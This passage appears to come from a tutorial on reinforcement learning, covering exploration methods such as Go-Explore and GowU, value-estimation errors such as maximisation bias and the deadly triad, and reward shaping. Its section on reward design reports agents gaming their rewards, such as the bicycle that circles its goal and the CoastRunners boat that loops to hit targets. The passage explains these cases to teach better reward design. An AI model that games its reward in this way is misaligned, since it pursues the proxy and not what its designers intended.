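Even when a novelty bonus measures novelty well, it fades once a place is familiar, whether or not the agent has explored what lies beyond. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues developed between 2019 and 2021, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In the row of cells, an agent that resumed from cell 3 and moved at random would need only two moves to the right.

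*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) develops this idea into a method called GowU. GowU runs a group of game copies in parallel and makes random moves in each for 3 to 20 steps. The leader is the surviving copy with the highest score so far, and ties go to the one whose current screen has the largest RND error. Any copy that has lost a life restarts from the leader's position. If all the copies lose a life, each returns to an earlier saved position. The RND error only helps decide which copy to continue from, so the agent never learns values for it. When the researchers removed the RND error, exploration failed.

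GowU's search produces trajectories but no policy, so a second phase trains a policy on the game's own rewards. This phase starts the agent near the end of a successful trajectory and moves the starting point back as the agent improves, so the agent never has to find the reward from far away. In the row of cells, the agent would start in cell 4, one move from the reward, then in cell 3, and so on.

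Mhammedi and Cohan compare these average scores on Montezuma's Revenge, taking the older ones from the original papers. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are later methods that use intrinsic rewards.

| Method | Year | Score | Returns to saved states during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 | No |
| Go-Explore, without knowledge of the game | 2021 | 43,791 | Yes |
| MEME | 2022 | 9,429 | No |
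| BYOL-Hindsight | 2023 | about 14,500 | No |
| GowU | 2026 | 196,312 | Yes |

The two highest scores come from methods that can restore a saved state. This is possible in simulators and with language models, where a program can restore earlier text, but a physical robot usually can't return to an exact earlier state. Go-Explore also needed a version of the game without randomness during exploration, whereas GowU worked with a version that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. GowU's worst training run still averaged a score of 130,501. GowU's search used up to 400 million frames per attempt on this game, and training the policy afterwards took far more.

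The method also works outside Atari. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand and one with a four-legged robot in a maze, the final policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts, using only camera images. For the hand tasks, Mhammedi and Cohan helped the search by adding a reward of +1 when the hand first touched the right object.

### What a novelty bonus does to the learned values

An agent that learns from the sum of the task reward and a bonus estimates the value of that sum, so even correct estimates can be wrong for the task. Suppose each move within the row of cells gives a bonus of 0.2. Staying in the row forever then has a value of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, twice the reward at the right exit, so the best policy is never to leave. Leaving from cell 4 becomes the better choice again once the bonus falls below 0.1.

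Because the bonus shrinks as the agent learns, these values also keep changing. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy on such a changing reward is inherently wasteful, so they keep the novelty measure out of the policy's training.

A common remedy is to learn two value functions, one for the task reward and one for the bonus, and combine them when choosing an action or updating the policy. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (2018) uses this approach. The designer can then discount the two kinds of reward differently or drop the bonus after training without separating it from the task values. But the bonus can still affect the task values through the policy. If it keeps the agent moving back or forward with equal probability, an on-policy critic that learns only from the task reward will value cell 1 at 0.174, while Q-learning can learn the optimal 0.729 from the same experience.

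It is also hard to choose the size of the bonus, because one large enough for Montezuma's Revenge can distract the agent in a game where rewards are easy to find. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues propose EIPO, which automatically lowers the weight of the bonus during training when the task reward is enough to guide the agent and raises it when the agent needs to explore. In tests on 61 Atari games, they reported consistent gains without tuning the weight by hand for each game.

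If the bonus is the error in predicting the next image, an agent watching random static on a television will keep getting the bonus because static is unpredictable. RND avoids part of this problem because its target is a fixed function of the image the agent has already received. But each frame of static is still a new image, and Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that RND can keep treating random observations as novel.

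*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases the exploration bonus on learning progress, meaning how much the agent's predictions improve. Predictions of static never improve, so the agent soon gets no bonus for watching it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. NGU, another novelty-based method, hadn't scored by 50 million steps, but the researchers had to write their own version of it because no official one exists.

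Predictable things can distract an agent too. Lintunen and Machado reward their agent for changing slow-moving features of the screen. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, the slowest feature at first followed the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. They then trained the same network to infer the agent's actions from the screens before and after each one, which favours features the agent controls. The slowest feature then followed the agent's position.

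### Exploring with longer actions

The odds in the row of cells are 1 in 160,000 because the agent needs a separate lucky choice at every step. If each exploratory choice lasted for four moves, a single choice of "right" would be enough, and the odds would be 1 in 20. GowU uses this idea by picking one random action for each copy of the game and mostly repeating it for a whole stretch.

Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado's agent, learns its longer actions. Researchers call these options, and each is a policy that the agent can follow for several steps as a single choice. Wayfarer first learns features of the screen that change slowly over its experience. A large change in such a feature often means that the agent has crossed into a part of the game that is hard to reach. For each of five features u, one option earns an intrinsic reward for increasing it and another for decreasing it:

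reward = ±[u(later screen) − u(earlier screen)]

A separate network learns only from the game's score and chooses among the 18 ordinary actions and these 10 options. The intrinsic rewards therefore shape the options but are not included in the estimates of future score.

In Private Eye, a detective game, one option learned to reach an important item within the first 6% of training. Reaching it with ordinary actions takes about 600 correct decisions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent tended to use options soon after finding a new room and ordinary actions once the room was familiar. The scores are medians after 200 million frames and include DreamerV3, an agent that also learns from imagined experience, for comparison.

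| Game | Human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 |

Wayfarer's median score on Montezuma's Revenge is above the human score, but its mean over the five runs, 4,187, is below it. Wayfarer achieved these scores without returning to saved states and while playing only one copy of the game at a time. Over ten difficult games at 100 million frames, the median result with options was 2.5 times the result without them, though the mean was only 1.2 times as high. But Wayfarer scored less than a third as much as Rainbow in Beam Rider, a shooting game, and did worse than random play in Skiing.

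In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned options for crossing a deadly puddle and climbing ladders, but it never achieved a positive average score. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has done so while learning from a single copy of the game. GowU, which can return to any saved position, averages 101,972 points.

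## Why can two agents with the same reward learn different values?

Two agents with the same exploration rule and reward function can still learn different values. One reason is that their update rules may estimate the values of different policies. Another is that estimation errors can grow, especially in a neural network, where the outcome also depends on the order of the data and on chance.

### Cliff walking

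Sutton and Barto compare Sarsa and Q-learning on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent has to get from S to G, and the ten cells marked C are a cliff.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .   top row
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .   edge
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

Each move gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. A move into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to S without ending the episode. Both agents are ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

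The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, so its return is −13. The path along the top row takes 17 steps and has a return of −17. An agent that never explores should therefore take the edge path.

One of the four actions is down, so an exploring agent steps off the cliff with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 in each edge cell. Its chance of falling somewhere along the ten cells is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. After a fall it starts again and may fall again, so it averages about 0.29 falls per episode. These falls lower its return by about 29 points, far more than the 4 points it gains from the shorter path. On the top row, no single random move can cause a fall.

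The two update rules handle this risk differently. Suppose the agent moves right into an edge cell where moving right again is worth −5 and moving down is worth −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for the walk from S). Q-learning's target uses the maximum, so it is always −1 − 5 = −6. Sarsa's target is −6 if the agent continues right, but −114 if it steps down. Ignoring moves up and left, Sarsa's average target is 0.975 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−114) = −8.7.

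Each cell's estimate is part of the target for the cell before it, so these reductions add up along the edge. Sarsa learns a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the path along the edge and sometimes falls off the edge, so it collects less reward per episode during training, even though it has learned the values of the optimal policy.

Sarsa's values are more useful if falls damage a real robot during training, and Q-learning's are more useful if the agent will stop exploring once it is trained.

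If ε decreases gradually to zero, both methods converge to the edge path. At ε = 0.01, the chance of a fall is only about 2.5%, and the edge path already beats the top row on average. Sarsa still has to try the edge again to learn this, so ε can't decrease too quickly.

Expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next actions, also accounts for the risk. In an experiment that Sutton and Barto reproduce, it did better than Sarsa over a wide range of step sizes. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so all the randomness in Sarsa's targets comes from the choice of the next action, and averaging removes it.

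### Maximisation bias

The maximum in Q-learning's target can also make the value estimates wrong. An earlier example showed this for untried actions in a neural network, but noisy rewards have the same effect in a table, even when the agent has tried every action.

In Sutton and Barto's example, every episode starts in state A. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left also gives 0 but leads to state B, which has many actions. Each of them ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Moving left therefore has an expected return of −0.1, which is worse than the 0 from moving right.

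Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once, keeping the reward as its estimate. The highest of the ten rewards averages about 1.44, so Q-learning's target for moving left is about 1.44 when it should be −0.1. The target is too high because Q-learning uses the estimate of the action with the luckiest reward, and that estimate includes the luck.

Sutton and Barto ran Q-learning on this problem 10,000 times with ε = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and no discounting. At first the agent moved left much more often than right. Even in the long run, it moved left about 10% of the time, while an ε-greedy agent that knew the true values would do so 5% of the time.

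Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂. At each step, the agent tosses a coin to decide which one to update. If it is Q₁, the update is

Q₁(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q₁(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ₂(Sₜ₊₁, a*) − Q₁(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ estimate in the next state. Q₁ may choose an action because of a few lucky rewards, but Q₂ learned from different rewards, so its estimate for that action doesn't share the luck. In state B, it averages about −0.1 once Q₂ has enough data. The method needs twice the memory but no more computation per step, and in this example it removed nearly all the harm.

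In 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reported that overestimation in Atari games was more common and severe than researchers had recognised. Its method, Double DQN, trains only one network. The current network chooses the next action, and an older copy, called the target network, estimates that action's value. The two networks share many errors, so some overestimation remains.

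In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method trains two value functions on different batches, and each uses the other to evaluate the actions it chooses. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47, with an aggregate score 31% higher.

Less overestimation didn't always mean better play, though. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two value functions completely separate networks, the estimates often became too low, and the advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Sharing layers preserves some errors common to both value functions, but it also seems to help the networks learn.

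### How estimates can diverge

Errors can also grow without noise or a maximum. In an example from Sutton and Barto, two states share a single weight, w. The estimated value is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. If every later reward is also 0, both true values are 0.

Suppose w starts at 10, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The TD target for the first state is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the TD error is 8 and w rises to 10.8. This increase in w also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6, so the next TD error is 8.64. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 22,000.

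On-policy learning prevents this because the agent also updates the second state's value when leaving that state. If the episode ends there with a reward of 0, the TD error is −21.6, and the update lowers w from 10.8 to 6.48. Off-policy learning may skip that correction. If the agent leaves the second state by an action that the evaluated policy would never take, the update has a weight of zero, and w stays too high.

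Sutton and Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy training and function approximation (estimating values with shared weights). Learning can be stable with any two of these, but with all three, the value estimates may diverge at every positive step size, even when the weights can represent the true values exactly.

Deep Q-learning combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, yet it often works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) tested 336 configurations on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. It limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The paper called estimates above 100 soft divergence.

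Value estimates rose above 100 in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning targets. They often passed a million, but they usually came back down below 100 and never grew without limit. Double Q-learning with a target network reduced the rate to about 10%. Other design choices also changed the rate for ordinary Q-learning.

| Change | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% down to 21% |
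| Sampling large TD errors more often from stored data | 52% up to 77% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% up to 67% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables, and the effect of network size surprised them. Runs with impossible value estimates tended to score worse. In some of these runs, the agent still played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because they ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

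### The primacy bias

Deep reinforcement-learning agents often store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times, so they reuse their early experience the most. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested whether this reuse can do lasting damage to an agent's learning.

In one experiment, two agents were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy actor-critic method, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One trained normally. The other collected 100 data points, updated its networks on them 100,000 times, and then continued with normal training. The second agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

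No one would train an agent that way, so the second experiment was milder. An agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh networks and the same settings. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the failed agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from them.

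This is consistent with the tandem experiment, because the new agent also added its own experience to the buffer, and adding their own experience helped the passive agents in that experiment too.

The remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. The scores below are averages over the middle half of results, with each method at its best settings. An Atari score of 1 equals human performance, and the maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

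| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, state measurements | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, camera images | 569 | 762 |

The confidence intervals for SAC overlap, so that gain is less certain than the other two. Resets mattered most when agents reused data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. Emptying the buffer along with the resets hurt performance badly.

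Even a reward the agent has received may not affect its learned values. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, a DrQ agent reached the goal in about 2% of its trajectories, but its critic learned nothing useful and its returns stayed near zero. With network resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. Exploration had already found the reward, so the problem was in how the network was trained.

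Researchers now usually treat the primacy bias as a form of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work has moved away from overfitting to early data as the explanation and toward measurable properties of the network, such as inactive neurons and growing weights. *AltNet* (2025) still called the precise cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causes mathematically and proposes a remedy for one, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning.

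In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (October 2026) trained SAC on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Plasticity loss was strongest early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more reliable on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as observation noise increased. But in the most difficult noisy settings, unstable TD learning was the main cause of failure. Combining resets with layer normalisation also did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

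*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PPO, a widely used on-policy method, the spread of the policy's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. Exploration may therefore affect both which data an agent collects and how well it can learn from that data.

### Different random seeds

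Two agents with identical code, settings and reward rules can learn different values if their random seeds differ. A program's random seed determines its sequence of random numbers, and so the agent's initial weights, exploratory actions and training batches. In a test on a simulated hovering task, *GzDRL* (2026) found that five runs with the same seed produced identical policies. Across five runs with different seeds, final returns varied by about 7% around their average.

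Small differences between agents can grow because each agent learns from data its own policy collects. For example, a few early coin tosses decided which exit the greedy agent settled on.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly. Published comparisons at the time often used fewer than five runs.

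Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 seeds for each of 59 control tasks. Only about a third of the sets of results were compatible with a normal distribution, and some had two peaks, one for successful runs and one for failed runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, which the usual mean and standard deviation would have hidden. In their supervised-learning experiments, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the possible range of scores. Many reinforcement-learning tasks had much wider spreads, though SAC varied less than PPO.

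Policies with similar scores can also behave differently. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some robot policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and regrasping it. This worked in simulation but was likely to fail on a real robot, where the timing and grip are less exact. The researchers therefore trained several seeds and kept the policy that performed best with noise added to its actions.

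In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) connect such differences to disagreements between value estimates. If one run values left at 0.70 and right at 0.60, and another run has these estimates reversed, agents that always take the highest-valued action will do opposite things. With Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 0.1, the first agent chooses left 73% of the time and the second 27%. At a temperature of 1, they choose left 52% and 48% of the time, respectively. Hussing and colleagues prove that raising the temperature in proportion to the disagreement limits how much the two policies can differ.

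A single run has no access to another run's estimates, so QED instead uses the disagreement between two critics within the same run. The temperature starts high and falls as this disagreement shrinks. Across 18 control tasks, QED reduced the differences between policies by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of returns by about half, although learning took somewhat more data.

Variation between seeds also makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives with three seeds each. Its measure of how strongly behaviour depended on the factor under study ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 under one objective and from +0.063 to +0.110 under the other. A comparison using only one seed per objective could therefore have favoured either objective.

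## What can a designer change, and how do the values respond?

A designer has six common ways to influence what an agent learns. Some change the optimal values, and others change only the estimates. A curriculum, which trains the agent on easier versions of the task first, can change both.

| What the designer changes | Effect on the optimal values | How the change reaches the estimates |
|---|---|---|
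| Reward rule | Changes them wherever the new reward matters | Only after a trajectory receives the new reward |
| Discount factor | Changes them wherever the reward is more than one step away | At the next update of any move to a state with a nonzero estimate |
| Starting values | None | Immediately, but the effect fades as the agent tries each action |
| Starting states | None | Through the states the agent visits more often |
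| Demonstrations | None | Through updates on actions the agent hasn't taken itself |
| Curriculum | Temporary, until the agent faces the full task | The estimates from one stage are the starting values for the next |

### The discount factor

In the row of four cells, the left exit is worth 0.1 from cell 1 at any discount factor γ, because its reward comes on the next step. The right exit is worth γ³ from there. The two are equal when γ is the cube root of 0.1, about 0.464, and the left exit is better when γ is lower. At γ = 0.4, the right exit is worth only 0.064 from cell 1. An agent that starts in cell 2 should still go right, because from there the right exit is worth 0.4² = 0.16 and the left exit is worth 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

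Suppose an agent has learned the values for γ = 0.9 and the designer then lowers γ to 0.4. On the next move right from cell 1, Q-learning's target is 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324, so the estimate for that move starts to fall from 0.729 before the agent reaches an exit. That estimate takes more episodes to fall below 0.1, because the estimates further along the row have to fall too.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one the learning algorithm uses, which is usually 0.99 or lower. If a self-driving car makes ten decisions a second and the discount factor is 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps 10% of its weight and one 69 seconds away keeps 0.1%. A lower discount factor makes learning more stable, but the algorithm optimises an objective further from the task's. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of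 the definition of any task that ends, and treating the algorithm's discount factor as a separate setting.

### Starting values, starting states and demonstrations

When rewards are rare, Sutton and Barto recommend giving the agent an initial guess at the values, v₀(s). The estimate is then

v(s, w) = w · x(s) + v₀(s)

where x(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state and the weights w start at 0. The agent begins with the guess, and learning adds a correction to it.

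A rough guess for each action's value is a quarter of the cell's number, so both actions start at 0.25 in cell 1, 0.5 in cell 2, 0.75 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. If a greedy Q-learning agent with a step size of 0.5 first leaves by the left exit, its estimate for that move falls from 0.25 to 0.175, so in the next episode it goes right instead of repeatedly leaving by the left exit.

Starting states can matter just as much. The greedy agent that broke ties by tossing a coin had a 1 in 120 chance of settling on the right exit when it started in cell 1. If every episode starts in cell 4 instead, the chance is 119 in 120, by symmetry. But an agent that always leaves directly from cell 4 learns nothing more about the other cells, so the designer has to move the starting point back in stages, as GowU does.

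Sutton and Barto trace this kind of curriculum to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who called it shaping. An animal trainer first rewards something the animal already does, then gradually asks for more. Similarly, a designer can change the rewards or the environment in stages, so that the agent receives rewards often at every stage.

A demonstration gives the agent a trajectory it might never have found. If the designer stores one walk to the right exit and Q-learning replays it many times, the estimates for moving right approach their optimal values. This works when the values are stored in a table, but Fujimoto and colleagues' robot experiments showed that a neural network can do very badly when it has only an expert's data.

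Inverse reinforcement learning instead aims to infer the expert's reward function from the demonstrations. The demonstrations can't determine that function exactly, because the same behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions. For example, walking right is optimal whether the right exit gives a reward of 1 or 1,000, and also when every reward is 0, since every policy is then optimal.

### How a bonus can backfire

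Suppose the designer pays a bonus b for every move right between cells, in addition to the rewards at the exits. This helps with exploration, because the agent's first step right now raises its estimate for that move. But the bonus also changes the task. In cell 4, with γ = 0.9, the agent can leave for a reward of 1, or it can step left to cell 3 and back again forever. Each round trip takes two moves and pays b on the second, so going back and forth is worth

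γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²) = 0.9b/0.19

At b = 0.2 this is 0.95, so leaving is still better. At b = 0.3 it is 1.42, so the best policy is never to leave. An agent that follows this policy from cell 1 gets a return of 1.85, but its return under the original rewards is 0, even though its value estimates may be perfectly accurate.

The change happens at b ≈ 0.211. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.02 is enough, because the agent gives more weight to the bonuses it will collect later.

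*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two well-known cases of this problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal without reaching it, because the reward for approaching exceeded any penalty for moving away. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to complete laps quickly, but its rewards came from hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

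Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not the steps they think will lead to it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that doesn't change which policies are best. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s) (phi), and adds the following to the reward for a move from s to s′:

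F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem that a policy that is optimal with these added rewards is also optimal without them. The potential can depend only on the state. If the task ends, the terminal states must have a potential of 0.

To prove this, take any trajectory that starts in S₀ and ends in S_T after T steps. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

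[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(S_T) − Φ(S_T₋₁)]

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice, once added and once subtracted, with the same power of γ. These terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀). Since the terminal state has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(S₀). The added rewards therefore lower the return of every trajectory from S₀ by the same amount, whatever the agent does. Averaging over trajectories gives, for every policy π,

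V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under the new rewards. Within a state, the values of all the actions and all the policies shift equally, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(S_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

The condition on terminal states is necessary. If the designer gave the left exit a potential of 1 and every other state 0, leaving by that exit would give a reward of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, which is more than the 0.729 for going right.

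Here are the added rewards in the row of cells if each cell's potential is a quarter of its number, the rough guess from earlier.

| Cell | Added for moving right | Added for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.175 | −0.275 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.325 |

The bonuses for moving right between cells are similar in size to b = 0.2, but the penalty for each step back is larger than the bonus for a step forward. Going from cell 4 to cell 3 and back adds −0.325 + 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.19. A straight walk to the right exit has a return of 0.729 − 0.25 = 0.479, as the theorem requires.

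With a perfect guess, Φ = V*, the agent would receive a reward of 0 for every correct move and an immediate penalty for every mistake, equal to what the mistake loses it in the long run. The reward for leaving by the left exit would be 0.1 − 0.729 = −0.629.

### Why shaping is the same as changing the starting values

Wiewiora later showed that Q-learning with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as Q-learning without it, if the unshaped agent's starting Q-values are higher by the potential Φ(s).

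Suppose that the shaped agent's estimate for every state and action is lower than the other agent's estimate Q(s, a) by Φ(s). If both agents make the same move, the shaped agent's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′[Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)]

All the potentials cancel, which leaves r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the other agent's TD error. The two estimates therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for every action in a state, the two agents also choose actions the same way, whether they both use greedy, ε-greedy or Boltzmann selection.

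The agent that started with the rough guess lowered its estimate for the left exit from 0.25 to 0.175. If it had instead started at 0 with shaping, it would have received 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 and lowered its estimate to −0.075, again 0.25 less than 0.175.

When values are stored in a table, this kind of shaping helps Q-learning only as much as better starting values would. For methods such as REINFORCE that update a policy directly from returns, Gupta and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the average update and can increase the variance. The potential shifts all returns from a state equally, so it gives no information about which action was better. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including the use of a table.

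### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the best policies stay the same. In a task that ends, the constant can change them because the agent collects it more times in longer episodes. With c = 0.2 in the row of cells, as with a novelty bonus of that size, the best policy is never to leave. With c = −0.3, from cell 1 the left exit is worth −0.2 and the right exit about −0.30, so the agent should leave by the left exit immediately. Walking to the right exit is best only if c is between about −0.26 and 0.11. According to Knox, adding a constant is safe if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length.

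Adding a constant to every reward can affect exploration even when it doesn't change the best policy. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant c is equivalent to lowering the starting values by c/(1 − γ). A negative constant therefore encourages exploration, as optimistic starting values do. A positive constant has the opposite effect, which can help in offline learning. In a grid where the only reward was +1 in the far corner, Q-learning learned faster with a negative constant than with ε-greedy exploration or a count-based bonus.

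Adding a constant c to every reward is potential-based shaping with the same potential Φ in every state, since γΦ − Φ is then a constant. Sun and colleagues' claim that a constant never changes the optimal policy holds only for tasks without an end, because a terminal state must have a potential of 0. To preserve the optimal policy in a task that ends, the designer would have to add c/(1 − γ) instead of c on the last step of an episode. With γ = 0.9 and c = −0.3, that is −3, and going right is again the best policy.

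### How people design rewards

According to Sutton and Barto, reward design is often informal trial and error. The designer trains an agent, judges its behaviour, adjusts the rewards if the agent learned too slowly or learned the wrong thing, and tries again. When Knox's group surveyed 24 experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

The group also asked experts to design rewards for a small task in which an agent must move between food and water. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward function to the algorithm and settings they were testing. One expert tried a reward function that led to a score of 138,092 with a deep Q-learning method, but finally chose one that led to a score of 1,031 with the same method.

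Most of the experts (83%) set the reward for each state by how desirable it seemed, and reasoned poorly about how rewards add up over time. One expert gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent could collect 0.3 at every step by staying near the water and never eating. When the food and water were 15 steps apart, 53% of the experts' reward functions had optimal policies that did the task badly.

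Knox reports similar mistakes in published research on self-driving cars. People would rather have a car stay parked than crash halfway through a trip, but seven of the nine reward functions his group could check gave the crash a higher return. For example, a car that gets +1 for each stretch of road and −1 for crashing has a return of 3 if it crashes after four stretches, but 0 if it stays parked. Knox recommends first writing a reward function for the outcomes, then putting any shaping rewards in a separate function, so the designer can see when the two returns diverge.

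Despite these risks, shaping has helped in some large projects. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota using a weighted sum of signals chosen by experts on the game. An agent rewarded only for winning and losing learned about ten times more slowly. In the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's agent received a reward for progress around the track. Overtaking risked a collision, so the agent learned to follow a fast opponent. It stopped doing this when the researchers added a reward for passing.

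### Automating the search for a reward

A program can also search for a reward function by trial and error, training an agent with each candidate and scoring the resulting behaviour by a separate measure of what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto report that the best reward function in such experiments sometimes differs from the designer's goal. An agent with limited time, information or computing power may get closer to that goal by pursuing something else. They compare this to evolution, which gave animals a taste for certain foods because animals can't directly measure nutritional value.

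Gupta and colleagues developed a method called BARFI that learns how to combine the original reward, r, with a designer's shaping reward, r_aux. The combination can take the form

f(s, a) + φ₂r(s, a) + φ₃r_aux(s, a)

where f is a learned function and φ₂ and φ₃ are learned weights. An inner loop trains a policy on this combined reward. An outer loop adjusts f and the weights to increase the policy's return under r alone. It also favours combinations that work with a low discount factor, because these give the agent useful feedback sooner.

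If the shaping reward is harmful, the outer loop can reduce φ₃ to 0. In the row of cells with b = 0.3, a policy that never leaves has a return of 0 under the original reward. With the original reward at full weight, leaving would become the best choice again if the bonus were reduced to less than about 70% of its size. In tests, the method performed well even with poorly designed shaping rewards. But it needs an original reward that correctly describes the task, and its theory assumes that the inner loop converges.

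### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on the agent's history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do.

A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. The reward can't make the right action in one state depend on the action taken in the other. One way to allow this dependence is to include the agent's earlier action in the state description.

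The problem doesn't arise if the designer wants a particular policy that chooses a fixed action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other is enough.

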